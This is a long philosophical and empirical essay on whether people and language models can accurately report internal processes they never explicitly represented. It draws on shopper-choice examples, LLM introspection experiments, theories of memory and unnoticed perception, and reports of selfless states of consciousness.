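# Whether agents can accurately report internal processes they never explicitly represented

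## What it means for a process never to have been represented

People explain how they reached their judgements, and language models do the same when asked. A self-report is any statement, true or false, about the speaker's own states or processes. Many self-reports describe steps that the speaker did not notice at the time and never recorded in a form they could consult later. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such reports can be accurate and whether an accurate one counts as self-knowledge. Researchers have recently begun to study the question experimentally in language models, where they can inspect and alter the process that the report describes.

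A shopper chooses between products on price and quality. Each product has a score out of ten for price (high means cheap) and another for quality, and the shopper always buys the one with the higher value of 0.7 × price + 0.3 × quality. Option A scores 8 for price and 4 for quality, and option B scores 5 and 9. A's total is 5.6 + 1.2 = 6.8 and B's is 3.5 + 2.7 = 6.2, so the shopper buys A. With equal weights B would have won, 7.0 to 6.0, so the choice depends on the weights. But the shopper has never thought about weights, and no state of the shopper represents that price counts for 0.7. The weights describe how the shopper chooses, roughly as a stiffness constant describes how a spring stretches.

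Afterwards a friend asks about the purchase, and the shopper answers, correctly, that price mattered more than quality. How could the shopper have got it right?

### Four routes to a true report

A fact is explicitly represented in a system when some state of the system has that fact as its content, so that the system can use or report it without working it out. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, give nearly the same definition, which requires an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. A shopper who resolved last month to put price first has such a state and need only consult it, but the shopper in the example has no such stored state to read out.

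*The Quine Test* (2026) tested whether a language model's written description of its own preferences would make a second model choose in the same way. When the preferences came from an explicitly stated policy, the description worked almost as well as the policy text. When they were the model's native preferences, descriptions of up to 2,000 words did not, on average, transfer them to the second model. The comparison does not isolate why those descriptions failed, so it does not establish that the native preferences were never stored in a readable form.

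The shopper might instead remember parts of the episode, such as looking at the price tags first or wincing at B's price. These memories are evidence about the weights without being memories of them, and how much the shopper can infer from them depends on what the shopper noticed at the time.

The shopper can infer the weights from past choices without remembering what went on in their head. Assume that the shopper adds up weighted scores and that the two weights sum to one. A and B tie when the price weight is 0.625, so buying A shows that the weight is higher than that. If the shopper also once chose a product scoring 5 and 8 over one scoring 7 and 3, the price weight must be below about 0.714. Together, the two choices put the weight between 0.625 and 0.714, and the friend could have done the same calculation. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based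 multi-attribute choice processes*, compare this with working out that a song is playing in your head because you have been humming it, rather than hearing the song. To check for such inference, they showed observers all the choices that another participant had made and paid them for describing accurately how that person chose. If observers do as well as the choosers, inference is enough to explain the choosers' accuracy.

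Finally, the shopper may be guessing from common opinion. Most people care about price, so "price mattered more" is a safe guess. Language models seem to do something similar. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they then did, and direct self-report correlated with behaviour at only 0.04. A control version that asked about a generic subject reached 0.16, so the little signal there was seems to concern AI assistants in general.

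All of these routes can produce the same true report, but not all of them depend on the facts in the same way. If the shopper's weights were reversed, so that quality counted for 0.7, the shopper would buy B, by 7.8 to 5.2. A shopper who reasons from the receipts would then say that quality mattered more, while one who guesses from common opinion would still say "price". That guess is a confabulation, a sincere report produced without access to the facts it describes, and it was one even under the original weights, when it happened to be right.

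The dispute is about what ways there are to learn about a process that nobody represented, and which of them give self-knowledge. Inference from receipts can be enough if a report only has to be true and responsive to the facts, but it doesn't provide privileged access, meaning a way of learning about one's own states that does better than an outsider with the same public evidence. A friend who saw the same receipts could have drawn the same conclusion. Most philosophers of mind reserve "introspection" for a way of learning about one's own states that other people lack, and disagree about what else it needs, though some researchers who study language models ask only for an accurate report with the right causal link to the internal state it describes.

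### Four senses of "not represented"

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "not represented", which covers several quite different situations.

**Not attended to.** Suppose option A carried a red discount sticker. The shopper's visual system registered the colour, so some state of the shopper carried information about the sticker, but the shopper did not notice it, meaning that they did not attend to it enough to form a belief about it. Dienes and Perner describe a comparable case from research on subliminal perception, in which a person sees the word "butter" too briefly to report it. On their account, the person represents the word but not the fact that a word was flashed. Representing the word is enough to make the person more likely to say "butter" when later listing milk products.

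A process can be unrepresented in the sense that the agent has no belief about it. But people seem to believe a great deal that they have never stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets. That person also believes, in a sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. A common proposal is that people implicitly believe whatever they can quickly derive from a stored belief, though the boundary is vague because quickness comes in degrees. By this standard, a shopper who had stored "price 0.7, quality 0.3" would implicitly believe that price counts for more. But the shopper in the original example has stored nothing about weights from which to derive that belief.

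A person can also believe something without attending to it. Someone who finds plaid ties hideous still believes they are hideous while thinking about something else. If memory is a store, as it is usually pictured, the belief is explicitly represented even then.

A tendency can be present only in how a system works, without being represented in it. The standard example is a chess program discussed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who heard the designer of a rival program say of it, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Nothing in the program amounted to that thought. The philosopher Cummins (1986) explains in *Inexplicit Information* how this could happen. Suppose the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move is good enough. Suppose also that its scoring rewards aggression, because the programmer had the later stages of the game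 in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive, so moves by the lesser pieces score too low and the program turns to the queen too soon. An observer can predict the early queen and exploit it, but the program has no state about early queens that it could report.

Cummins goes further, arguing that even if the programmer had written in the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", a system that merely executes it would not believe it, any more than a rubber band believes that it should stretch when pulled. The system cannot use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or test it against evidence. By contrast, the program does build a representation of the position of the pieces and consults it.

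Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, would put this differently. Spitzer discusses Dennett's example of a pocket calculator, which gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic, and argues that its circuitry *tacitly represents* how to add. This seems to be a real disagreement about the word "representation", but it has limited bearing on self-report, because Spitzer agrees that the calculator does not consult its circuitry to find out how to add. The calculator therefore has nothing to read out, whatever we call its circuitry, and the shopper likewise cannot read out the 0.7.

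A system can represent something without representing it as its own state. A first-order representation is about the world or the task, such as "the cup is red" or "A is cheap". A second-order representation, or metarepresentation, is about one of the system's own states, such as "I am seeing red" or "I am giving cheapness a lot of weight". Dienes and Perner point out that knowledge can have explicit content while leaving implicit both the attitude (that this is *knowledge*) and the self (that it is *mine*). Someone who takes an animal to be a cat has a state about the cat, but may have no state about knowing that it is a cat. It is hard to tell from behaviour which kind of state is involved. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes an imaginary creature trained to call out when it sees red, and notes how hard it is to tell whether the creature is responding to a red apple or to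 a representation of its own experience of the apple.

Dienes and Perner argue that a system that explicitly represents itself as knowing something must also explicitly represent what it knows. So if no state has the weights as its content, no state can represent them as the shopper's own. But a system can represent something without representing itself as knowing it, so what the shopper can use to make a report depends on what was represented. The unnoticed sticker left a trace that might remain in memory. The shopper can draw on a first-order state such as "A is cheap", though how the shopper gets from that state to a claim about the shopper is an open question. If a weight exists only in how the choosing works, the shopper has nothing to recall or read out and can only infer or guess, unless some further mechanism forms a state about the weight.

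### Process and product

A shopper who says "I prefer A" is reporting a product, the judgement they reached. If they add "because I weighed price more heavily", they are also reporting a process, the steps that led to that judgement. The distinction matters because sceptics about self-report have mostly doubted reports of processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), even the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who denied that people have access to the causes of their judgements, held that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty". Hardly anyone claims introspective access to every mental process. Philosophers generally agree, for instance, that introspection cannot reach the early stages of vision.

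Different processes can lead to the same choice. A shopper who ignores quality and buys whatever is cheapest also takes A. Morris and colleagues fitted several models of choice to their participants' decisions and found that only 40% had used the full weighted sum, while the rest had used some simplifying shortcut. Both kinds of shopper could truthfully say that price mattered more, but only one who weighed the two attributes could truthfully say "I weighed price against quality." A report can therefore be right about which attribute dominated but wrong about how the shopper chose.

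The line between process and product is not perfectly sharp here. A price weight of 0.7 can be seen as a setting in the process of choosing or as a standing preference for cheap things. Such a preference is an attitude, and even someone who doubts that people know their own mental processes might accept that they know their attitudes. Accurately reporting attribute weights in an experiment therefore does not by itself show access to the steps of a decision.

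### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers that transform them. Components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the current token's list. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, and they differ from text to text. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

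Each layer transforms its input using another set of numbers, the network's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. In the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. Later stages favour answers that people find helpful or that pass an automatic check. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

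These network weights are different from the shopper's 0.7, which is an attribute weight that summarizes a pattern of choices in a single number. A large model has billions of network weights, and none of them has to correspond to price.

If a model chooses as the shopper does, the fact that price counts for 0.7 might be written in its text, where the model can copy it. A pattern of activations might carry the fact instead, or it might be present only in the effect that the network weights have on choices. A model does not receive its own network weights as input, and the activations from one conversation are gone when the next begins, unless someone has stored them.

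Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, turned the shopper example into an experiment. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had a randomly drawn weight for each of five attributes, and chose the option with the larger weighted sum. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights inferred from the models' own choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

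The design rules out most of the routes available to the shopper. The models could not recall or reason from an earlier choice, because the conversation contained none. Common opinion was little help because the weights were random, and the same models achieved correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning. The remaining explanations seem to be that the models used some kind of read-out, or that fine-tuning on the choices might have instilled, as a side effect, a disposition to give matching reports without any introspection. Plunkett and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves and take no position on whether the models introspected.

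A follow-up shows that a model can use attribute weights well before it can report them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) ran a similar task on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and saved copies during fine-tuning. In an early copy, the attribute weights revealed by the model's choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but with the model's reports at only about 0.25. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. Switching off parts of the fine-tuning layer by layer indicated that the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier between the two copies. In a smaller model with 40 layers, fine-tuning only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced clearly better reports than fine-tuning all of them.

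Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the information has to appear early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it. They do not explain why the information moves. They also allow that some accurate models may be what they call correct confabulators, whose reports match their choices but come from a different mechanism.

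## Remembering what was perceived but not noticed

Some time after the purchase, the friend asks whether option A had a discount sticker. The shopper pictures the shelf and says it had a red one. The shopper had formed no belief about a sticker while in the shop. If the answer comes from memory, then the shopper has learned a new fact by remembering, and people can sometimes report things they did not notice at the time.

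The philosopher G. W. Leibniz described this kind of recall around 1704 in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (2005, in Jonathan Bennett's English version). He observed that many of our perceptions slip by, but if someone draws our attention to a noise just after we have heard it, we remember it and are aware of having had some sense of it. Leibniz concluded that we constantly have perceptions that we don't notice because they are too small and numerous or because they never change. People who live beside a mill, for example, stop noticing its sound, though it still reaches their ears. He also argued that when we hear the roar of the sea, we must have some perception of each wave, since a hundred thousand nothings cannot add up to something.

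These examples differ in what a person could recover. Someone beside the mill can notice its sound at any moment by listening for it, and someone who didn't notice a noise can recall it if prompted soon enough. But nobody can recall the sound of one particular wavelet, although it contributed to the roar. The steps of a decision might also be impossible to recall, even though they contributed to the outcome.

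The philosopher Ned Block gives a modern example. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realise that a deafening pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. On Block's account, you had been hearing it all along, in the sense that there was something it was like for you to hear it, which he calls phenomenal consciousness. At noon you also gained access consciousness, meaning that the content of the experience became available for reasoning and for controlling what you did and said. Block notes that you might come to believe only that there has been a noise, or also that you have been hearing it. The argument relies only on the belief about the noise, which is a first-order representation.

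*Access and what it is like* (1995), a commentary on Block's paper, denies that the drill separates the two kinds of consciousness and argues that, on some plausible readings of the terms, they are the same thing. If so, either the noise was already available to you before noon or you were not experiencing it. A defence from memory can survive this dispute, because it requires only that the noise left something behind that you can use at noon. But the drill is a slightly awkward example, because it is still running at noon, so you could be hearing it then and inferring that it didn't just start. The hum of a refrigerator is a better example, because people often notice it only when it stops and there is nothing left to hear. Determining how much people actually recover in such cases requires experiments.

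### A new belief on old grounds

Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, argues against preservationism about justification, the widespread view that memory can preserve knowledge and justification but cannot generate them. The opposing view is generativism. According to preservationism, if you now know something from memory, you must have known it earlier, and that earlier knowledge must have come from a source other than memory, such as perception or testimony.

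The shopper's sticker fits the pattern of one of Lackey's cases, in which a person perceives a fact while attending to something else and forms no belief about it. When something later prompts them to think back, they recall what they saw and come to believe it, apparently with good justification. But they did not know the fact before then, because knowledge requires belief.

Lackey's critics accept most of this. In *Preserving Preservationism*, Senor (2007) grants that memory is generative here in an "obvious sense" but sets the case aside because memory has also produced a new belief. Senor disputes the claim that memory can improve the epistemic standing of a belief the person already had. Jordi Fernández thinks that memory generates justification, but objects that this case fails to show it, because in the shop the shopper lacked a justified belief about the sticker only by having no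 belief about it at all.

Epistemologists distinguish between having good grounds for a claim (propositional justification) and believing the claim on those grounds (doxastic justification). The shopper who looked straight at the sticker arguably had the grounds at the time. The belief came later, through memory, but its grounds are still that the shopper saw the sticker. This seems right if an experience can be a ground without the person attending to it. If a ground has to be something the person could have used at the time, a badly distracted shopper may have had none, and memory would contribute more to the justification.

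That dispute matters more for the theory of memory than for self-report. Fernández agrees with Lackey that the person ends up with a new justified belief based on memory, which is enough for an accurate report.

Lackey's main cases are meant to support a stronger claim, that memory can improve an existing belief. Nora's friends have persuaded her that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, whom she knows to be an atheist and truthful, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian, and she believes him before her suspicion of atheists comes to mind. Years later she has forgotten the suspicion but still believes what Calvin told her. Lackey holds that Nora did not know this at first, because her view of atheists counted against it, but that she knows it now.

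Senor replies that a forgotten objection can still count against a belief, just as forgotten evidence can still support one. Most people who know that Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theater, for example, have forgotten who told them. Senor also argues that Lackey's conclusion would not follow even if Nora does now know, because the support for her belief came from Calvin, and forgetting the objection only removed an obstacle to her knowing.

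Not everyone would accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes a view on which merely seeming to recollect something gives a person some justification for believing it, as long as they have no reason for doubt. On that view, memory easily gives both Nora and the shopper justification. But forgetting an objection doesn't help someone who never formed a belief, so the case of the distracted perceiver is the relevant one for unnoticed processes.

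### Simple seeing and simple remembering

If an unnoticed sticker can lead to a belief days later, something other than a belief must connect the two. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished seeing a thing from seeing that something is so, and this distinction suggests what the connection could be.

To see *that* Ava is waving, you have to know that she is waving, so it must be true, you must believe it, and you must have the concept of waving. You can see Ava waving without that belief or concept, for instance if you recognise neither her nor the gesture. Dretske calls this simple seeing. It requires only that the thing looks some way to you and looks different from its immediate surroundings. You don't need to have any beliefs about the thing, though you may have some.

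Schwartz (2022), in *Simple Remembering*, argues that if Dretske's arguments establish simple seeing, parallel arguments establish simple remembering. Simple remembering would be consciously remembering an object or event without needing any conscious belief about it. Schwartz does not try to defend Dretske against every critic.

One of the arguments is from consistency. A person can see their aunt while taking her for a mannequin or a hologram, and Dretske holds that seeing her is consistent with any belief about her, true or false, whereas beliefs can contradict each other. Schwartz finds the same contrast in memory. Remembering that a person first travelled to space in 1961 conflicts with believing that this is false, but someone can picture a scene from childhood without conflict whatever they believe about it, even that they invented it.

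Another argument draws on animal perception and memory. A mouse can hear a piano about as well as you can, presumably without having the concept of a piano. If released a few blocks away, it may find its way home, as you do. In a 1946 experiment, Edward Tolman and colleagues trained rats to take one path to a reward, then blocked it and opened 18 new ones. More rats chose the most direct path than any other, although they had never used it. Schwartz takes such results to show that rats store something like a map, and that people remember places in a similar way. Maps also differ from beliefs in that you can deny a statement about Boston, but, as the philosopher Heck points out, no map is the negation of your map of Boston. This is good evidence that some memory does not consist of beliefs, but weaker evidence that such memory is conscious. For the latter, Schwartz mainly argues that a map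 would be pointless unless experience could place you on it and its contents could guide you.

The argument from seeing without noticing matters most here. To form a belief about something, you have to single it out, and to single it out is to notice it. But you can see every book on a friend's shelves without singling each one out, so you see some books about which you have no beliefs. Dretske sometimes demonstrates this with two arrays of circles that are identical except for one extra circle. Readers who look over both arrays see the extra circle but may not notice that the arrays differ.

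The philosopher Michael Tye objects that seeing a whole group does not imply seeing each member. On Tye's view, you see a thing only if you can mentally point to it and ask "What's that?" If you fix your eyes on a plus sign next to a row of bars, you can't do this for the fifth bar. Schwartz answers that the argument doesn't rely on things seen so indistinctly. You could look directly at every book, see each one clearly, and still form no belief about one of them. That book meets Tye's condition because you could have singled it out, even though you didn't. Tye's objection seems to apply to Leibniz's wavelet, which nobody could have picked out, but not to a red sticker in plain view.

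Schwartz imagines someone recalling the way from their department to a restaurant so they can direct a colleague. Shops, intersections, a café and a park with trees come to mind. One tree near the corner of the park is part of the remembered scene, but the person doesn't pick it out or form a belief about it. Schwartz concludes that the person's memory of that tree is simple.

This falls short of what Lackey's case needs. The shopper failed to notice the sticker while looking at it, whereas the person fails to notice the tree while remembering it and may well have noticed it when they walked past. The example also assumes that the person once saw the tree they now picture. People often fill in remembered scenes with plausible detail, and a park is a likely place to imagine a tree.

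Schwartz's remaining argument comes closer. In George Sperling's experiments, participants saw an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for a fraction of a second. After it disappeared, a high, middle or low tone indicated which row to report. They could report whichever row the tone picked out, but not much more. Dretske infers that they saw all the letters, since they could have reported any of them. Schwartz adds that they must also have remembered all the letters for a moment, because the array had gone before the tone sounded. Here people see something, retain it and only then form a belief about it, as Lackey's case requires. But the memory faded before participants could read off the other rows, and they were watching the display closely. A distracted shopper who recalls a sticker days later would be doing something much harder.

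### The painter who thought the scene was imaginary

Even if a trace of something unnoticed lasts for years, using it may not count as remembering. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher tested this with an example in their 1966 paper "Remembering". A painter is asked to paint an imaginary scene and produces a farmyard, with a house of a particular shape and colour and several people in particular clothes. The painter's parents recognise it as a farm the painter saw once, in childhood. The match is too close to be an accident, yet the painter sincerely believes the scene is made up. Martin and Deutscher conclude that the painter is remembering the farm.

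They explain this with a causal condition. To remember something, a person must represent it now, and their past experience of it must have helped produce a state, or a series of states, in them that finally helped produce the present representation. Requiring these states to be in the person helps distinguish remembering from relearning. If you describe a car accident to a friend, forget it completely and then hear about it from your friend, the causal chain from your experience to your present belief runs through your friend. The condition covers private things such as an itch as well as public ones such as the accident. It doesn't require the person to have attended to the thing at the time or to believe now that it happened.

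Hoerl (2014), in *Remembering events and remembering looks*, rejects this reading and distinguishes remembering *seeing* something from remembering *what it looks like*. You can know what the Mona Lisa looks like without recalling any time you saw it, and you use that knowledge when you imagine the picture on your living-room wall. Hoerl thinks the painter uses this kind of knowledge. The painter consciously knows what farmyards and farm people look like, but has to paint each one in some particular way, and the childhood visit can influence those choices without the painter being aware of it.

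Hoerl objects that the painter does not even seem to be remembering. Merely lacking the belief "I am remembering" would not be a problem, since someone can have a real memory and distrust it. To count this as remembering an event, Martin and Deutscher need to stipulate that the painter saw the farm only once. But people also remember things they did repeatedly, such as visiting the Louvre, without being able to tell the visits apart. Once the causal theory allows for that, it seems to make nearly every use of visual imagination a memory of past events, because nearly every image draws on things the person has seen. Hoerl adds that a purely causal explanation leaves the performance baffling, as though the painter's hand had moved without conscious control.

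Hoerl's description of the painter's state of mind seems more plausible, but on both accounts a trace of the childhood visit explains why the picture matches the farm. Both also allow the painter to be wrong about the process that produced the picture. If asked how it came about, the painter will say "I made it up", which is false.

### What the earlier experience must have contained

Openshaw's *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition* sets out two requirements for successful remembering. The *previous awareness condition* is that a person can remember a particular thing, such as an event, an object or a sensation, only if they had an earlier experience in which they were aware of it by some means other than memory. *Preservationism* is that a person can remember something as having been a certain way only if an earlier experience made them aware of its being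 that way, or some more specific way. For example, someone who saw a scarlet bicycle can remember it as red. Openshaw's preservationism concerns the content of a memory, whereas Senor's concerns its justification.

Neither requirement mentions belief, so whether the shopper can remember the sticker depends on what counts as awareness. Openshaw asks whether the earlier awareness must be conscious, attentive and reflective or can sometimes be unconscious or inattentive, and leaves the question open. The sticker and the drill both qualify if awareness can be inattentive, but if it must be attentive, the shopper cannot remember the sticker, whatever trace it left. Simple seeing is a reason to accept inattentive awareness, because the sticker looked some way to the shopper even though they did not notice it.

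If unconscious awareness were enough, far more would count as remembered, possibly including the briefly flashed word "butter". But that word influenced what people said later without giving them anything they could recognise as a past event. If such influence counts as remembering, it is hard to say how remembering something differs from being influenced by it.

The epistemic theory of memory is stricter. It holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person remembers *that* something is so only if they know it, and stronger versions add that they must have known it before. On those stronger versions, the shopper can't remember that there was a sticker. Dretske's distinction still allows the shopper to remember the sticker itself and only now come to know that it was there.

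Openshaw also discusses Sally, who has just learned what chess is and now remembers Alice and Bill playing chess yesterday. When she saw them, she lacked the concept of chess, and to her they were just two people at a table doing something unfamiliar. Whether this is a counterexample to preservationism depends on whether an experience can present something as complex as playing chess, or only simpler features such as shapes and movements. Similarly, a shopper might recall looking back and forth between two price tags while deciding what to buy, and only later learn to describe this as comparing the options on price. If the experience presented only the looking, the shopper's description of it as a comparison comes from their new understanding rather than from memory.

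### Details that nobody perceived

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian goes further and defends memory for details that the person did not perceive at all. His evidence is boundary extension, in which people remember a photograph as showing a wider view than it did and tend to include more of the surroundings when they draw it from memory. Suppose someone sees part of a row of rubbish bins against a picket fence and later remembers an extra bin, which had been just out of view. In a scene this regular, the addition is probably correct. Michaelian appeals to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If memory usually gets such additions right, it justifies the person's belief in a bin they never saw.

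According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prevailing view is that memory for events normally constructs new content, and there is little evidence that this makes it less accurate in general. The implications for justification are more controversial. Fernández replies that if the regularity of the scene makes it reasonable to believe in the extra bin later, the belief was just as reasonable when the person was looking at the other bins. In *The Justification of Reconstructive and Reproductive Memory Beliefs*, Salvaggio argues that preservationism is right about beliefs that memory reproduces, but that beliefs that memory reconstructs can owe their justification to a reliable process, even if the person never held them before.

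Openshaw argues against inferring when memory succeeds from how it works. Fernández describes remembering his father shooting a rabbit and picturing a silver belt buckle that he could not have seen from where he stood. He knows the belt well, and his father was wearing it. Openshaw accepts that the same psychological process might produce both the buckle and the rest of the scene. A preservationist can still say that Fernández remembers the shooting and represents the buckle correctly, but does not accurately *remember* the buckle. On this view, the findings about construction describe the process of remembering but don't settle what makes a memory successful.

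Unlike the others, Michaelian's argument doesn't require an earlier state with the right content, which makes it attractive as an account of self-report, but it also has a serious drawback. Suppose the shopper's memory fills in "I compared the prices" because that is what people usually do in shops. The report may well be true, and the process may even be reliable if most shoppers do compare prices. But if this shopper had grabbed the nearest product, memory might have filled in the same thing. The shopper would then be guessing from general knowledge while seeming to remember, and a friend with the same knowledge could fill the gap equally well.

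Fernández's own defence of generativism is more promising in one respect. On this account, a memory represents itself as coming from a past perception. The original perception could not have represented this, since the memory did not yet exist. Memory would therefore justify a belief about the person's own mental history that they had no justification for earlier. But that belief is about where the memory came from, not how the person reached a judgement.

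### How far memory reaches into a decision

The shopper might later remember several things involved in the decision. The sticker was in view, and the shopper may have winced at B's price without noticing the wince. A person can feel a wince, and both Openshaw's condition and Martin and Deutscher's causal theory allow for remembering sensations. If inattentive awareness is enough, the shopper could later recall the wince and report it truthfully.

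Unlike something perceived but not noticed, the weight the shopper gave to price was never represented in any of the shopper's states. Counting unconscious awareness doesn't change this, because even unconscious awareness of the weight would require a representation of it. The shopper could construct an answer about the weight from memory, but would have to draw on something other than a trace of the weight itself.

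Some steps fall between these, in that the brain may represent them without the person experiencing them. Perhaps some state in the shopper's brain carried a running total for each option. Whether the shopper could ever remember those totals depends partly on Openshaw's open question about unconscious awareness, and partly on whether such states leave a lasting trace. Examples about noises and stickers can't settle this, because they all involve things that people could easily have noticed if they had been paying attention.

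Remembering an influence is also different from knowing that it was one. Leibniz thought that unnoticed perceptions often decide what we do, even whether we turn left or right. Suppose the red sticker did tip the shopper towards A. Recalling the sticker gives the shopper a true belief about the shelf, but it doesn't tell them that the sticker affected their choice, because they never perceived its effect, even inattentively. They have to infer that they chose A because of the sticker, and the friend could make the same inference after hearing about it. The shopper does have better access to the evidence, since nobody else can recall an unnoticed wince, and the friend may never learn of it unless the shopper reports it.

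## Remembering a state in which the self was not represented

Some people report a feature of their own minds that, if they are right, they did not represent at the time. After deep meditation or a psychedelic drug, they say that they were conscious but had no sense of self. One person who had taken 5-MeO-DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic, wrote, "I wasn't me any longer. There was no me." Another, who had taken psilocybin, described losing any sense of having a body or being somewhere in space. People with severe depersonalisation disorder, who feel detached from themselves, sometimes give similar reports.

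Many philosophers hold that being conscious always involves being conscious of oneself in some way. Millière and Newen (2022) call this the Ubiquity Thesis in *Selfless Memories*. Reports of states without self-awareness are the main evidence against it. In *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, Coseru (2024) argues that experience keeps a subjective dimension even when a drug dissolves the ego. Coseru suggests that there would be nothing it is like to be in a state without this dimension. Letheby argues instead that some states caused by fast-acting psychedelics are conscious but lack self-awareness.

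Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-consciousness. Millière, in *The varieties of selflessness*, distinguishes six notions of it and argues that each is plausibly missing from some conscious state. But it doesn't follow that all six are ever missing at once, so the case for total selflessness depends heavily on people's reports of losing all sense of self, which they mostly give afterwards, from memory.

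### The Memory Challenge

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objected in 2003 that reporting a past state in which the self was not represented is a "performative self-contradiction". When you report the episode as part of your own past, you presuppose that you were there in some sense, yet you deny that you were. The Buddhist philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti had already argued that when you remember an object, you also remember that you yourself perceived it, which would be impossible if you had not been self-conscious at the time.

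Millière and Newen call this objection the Memory Challenge and set it out as an argument:

1. Someone who reports a selfless episode describes it as an experience that they had, and as one that lacked any kind of self-consciousness.
2. A person can accurately recall and report an experience as one that they had only if they were self-conscious while having it.
3. So if an experience lacked any kind of self-consciousness, the person who had it cannot later recall and report it accurately as their own.
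4. So reports of selfless episodes are at least partly inaccurate, and we cannot trust them.

The argument is compatible with selfless episodes happening, but it implies that nobody could learn about them from the people who had them. According to the weaker version, a person who reports a selfless episode remembers a real episode but is wrong that it was selfless, because they were self-conscious at the time. According to the stronger version, nobody can store a selfless episode in memory at all, so every report of one is a confabulation.

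These reports sound contradictory partly because of the word "I". If Mary says after meditating, "I did not exist," she may mean that she was no longer conscious of herself, which is coherent. Taken literally, her statement would mean that she was meditating while she did not exist, which is absurd. Millière and Newen read "there was no me" in the first way, as a claim that the sense of self was missing rather than the person. Some people who give such reports seem to notice the difficulty and put "I" in scare quotes or avoid it. Reading the reports this way makes them coherent, but the claim that remembering an episode as your own requires self-consciousness at the time still needs an answer.

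### What recall adds

Millière and Newen's answer relies on a view of memory as both storage and construction. A memory trace keeps only the gist of an episode. When something prompts recall, the mind uses general knowledge to fill out the gist into a full scenario, which the person then describes. A representation of the self could enter at any of these stages, so it need not have been in the gist.

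Suppose you remember giving a lecture last week. During the lecture you felt your body as your own and saw the students in front of you. If the memory preserves this, it contains what Millière and Newen call "first-order" self-representation, because the self is part of the remembered experience. When you recall the lecture, you are also aware that the person at the front of the hall is you, which they call self-involvement. And you have a sense of ownership over the memory, because it seems to come from an experience you had yourself. They classify self-involvement and ownership as "second-order" because both concern how the memory relates to you.

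A person can take themselves to be in a remembered scene without taking the memory to come from their own experience. After a head injury, a patient known as R.B. could still recall scenes from his earlier life in detail and knew that he had been in them, but they felt as if they had happened to someone else. A milder example is picturing your own first steps while knowing that you got the story from your parents. Both features can also be missing. You might picture the French team celebrating their 2018 World Cup win, a scene you weren't in, without realising that you watched it on television.

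R.B.'s case is useful evidence because his injury came after the experiences he remembered. He presumably had those experiences in the normal way, so a sense of ownership over a memory seems to depend on something that happens at recall. The case is not conclusive, since the injury might have stopped him from retrieving something that was stored in the memory trace.

On this account, someone who went through a selfless episode stores a gist with no self in it. Recall adds self-involvement and ownership, as it normally does, without changing the remembered experience. The person can say "I had an experience in which I was not there", and both parts of the report can be correct. What recall adds is true, because anyone who has a memory trace of living through an episode did live through it. Fernández's account, on which a memory represents its own origin, involves a similar addition.

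A defender of the Memory Challenge might ask how you can remember an episode as yours if there is no self in the gist. Millière and Newen reply that the self's presence in a scene would be a poor guide anyway, because you also appear in scenes you imagine. They suggest that the mind keeps track of how a scenario arose, so if you made it up, you can usually remember doing so. Memories of the surrounding events also help you identify an episode as yours. The person who took psilocybin remembered the drug taking hold, then a void, then time and geometry coing back "part by part". Having memories from both sides of the void makes it easy to infer that the void was part of the same person's experience.

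This seems to be a good answer to the Memory Challenge as stated, because a person can later recognise an episode as their own even if it did not contain a self. Whether the episode lacked a self is a separate question.

### Lin's four combinations

Lin (2021), in *Memory and retrospective reports of totally selfless states of consciousness*, is more cautious about the same reports. Assuming that the original experience was totally selfless, Lin asks whether the information the person stored included the self, and whether the scene they later recall does.

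| Self in what the person stored? | Self in the recalled scene? | Lin's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ruled out, because a selfless experience gives the person no self to store |
| Yes | No | Ruled out for the same reason |
| No | Yes | Possible, but arguably not genuine memory |
| No | No | Possible and genuine, but a strange kind of recollection |

The philosopher Sven Bernecker's view gives a reason to doubt a memory that adds a self to the scene. He holds that a genuine memory must fit the person's original perception as well as the facts. Philosophers who think memory constructs its content reject this requirement. The dispute may not matter much here, because someone who recalled the scene with a self in it would have little reason to say the self was absent.

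The remaining possibility is that the person recalls the scene as they experienced it, with no self in it. Lin describes this as the reverse of R.B.'s condition. R.B. remembered scenes with himself in them but did not feel that the memories were his, whereas this person feels that the memory is theirs but finds no self in the scene. Lin notes that Millière and Newen propose a similar solution.

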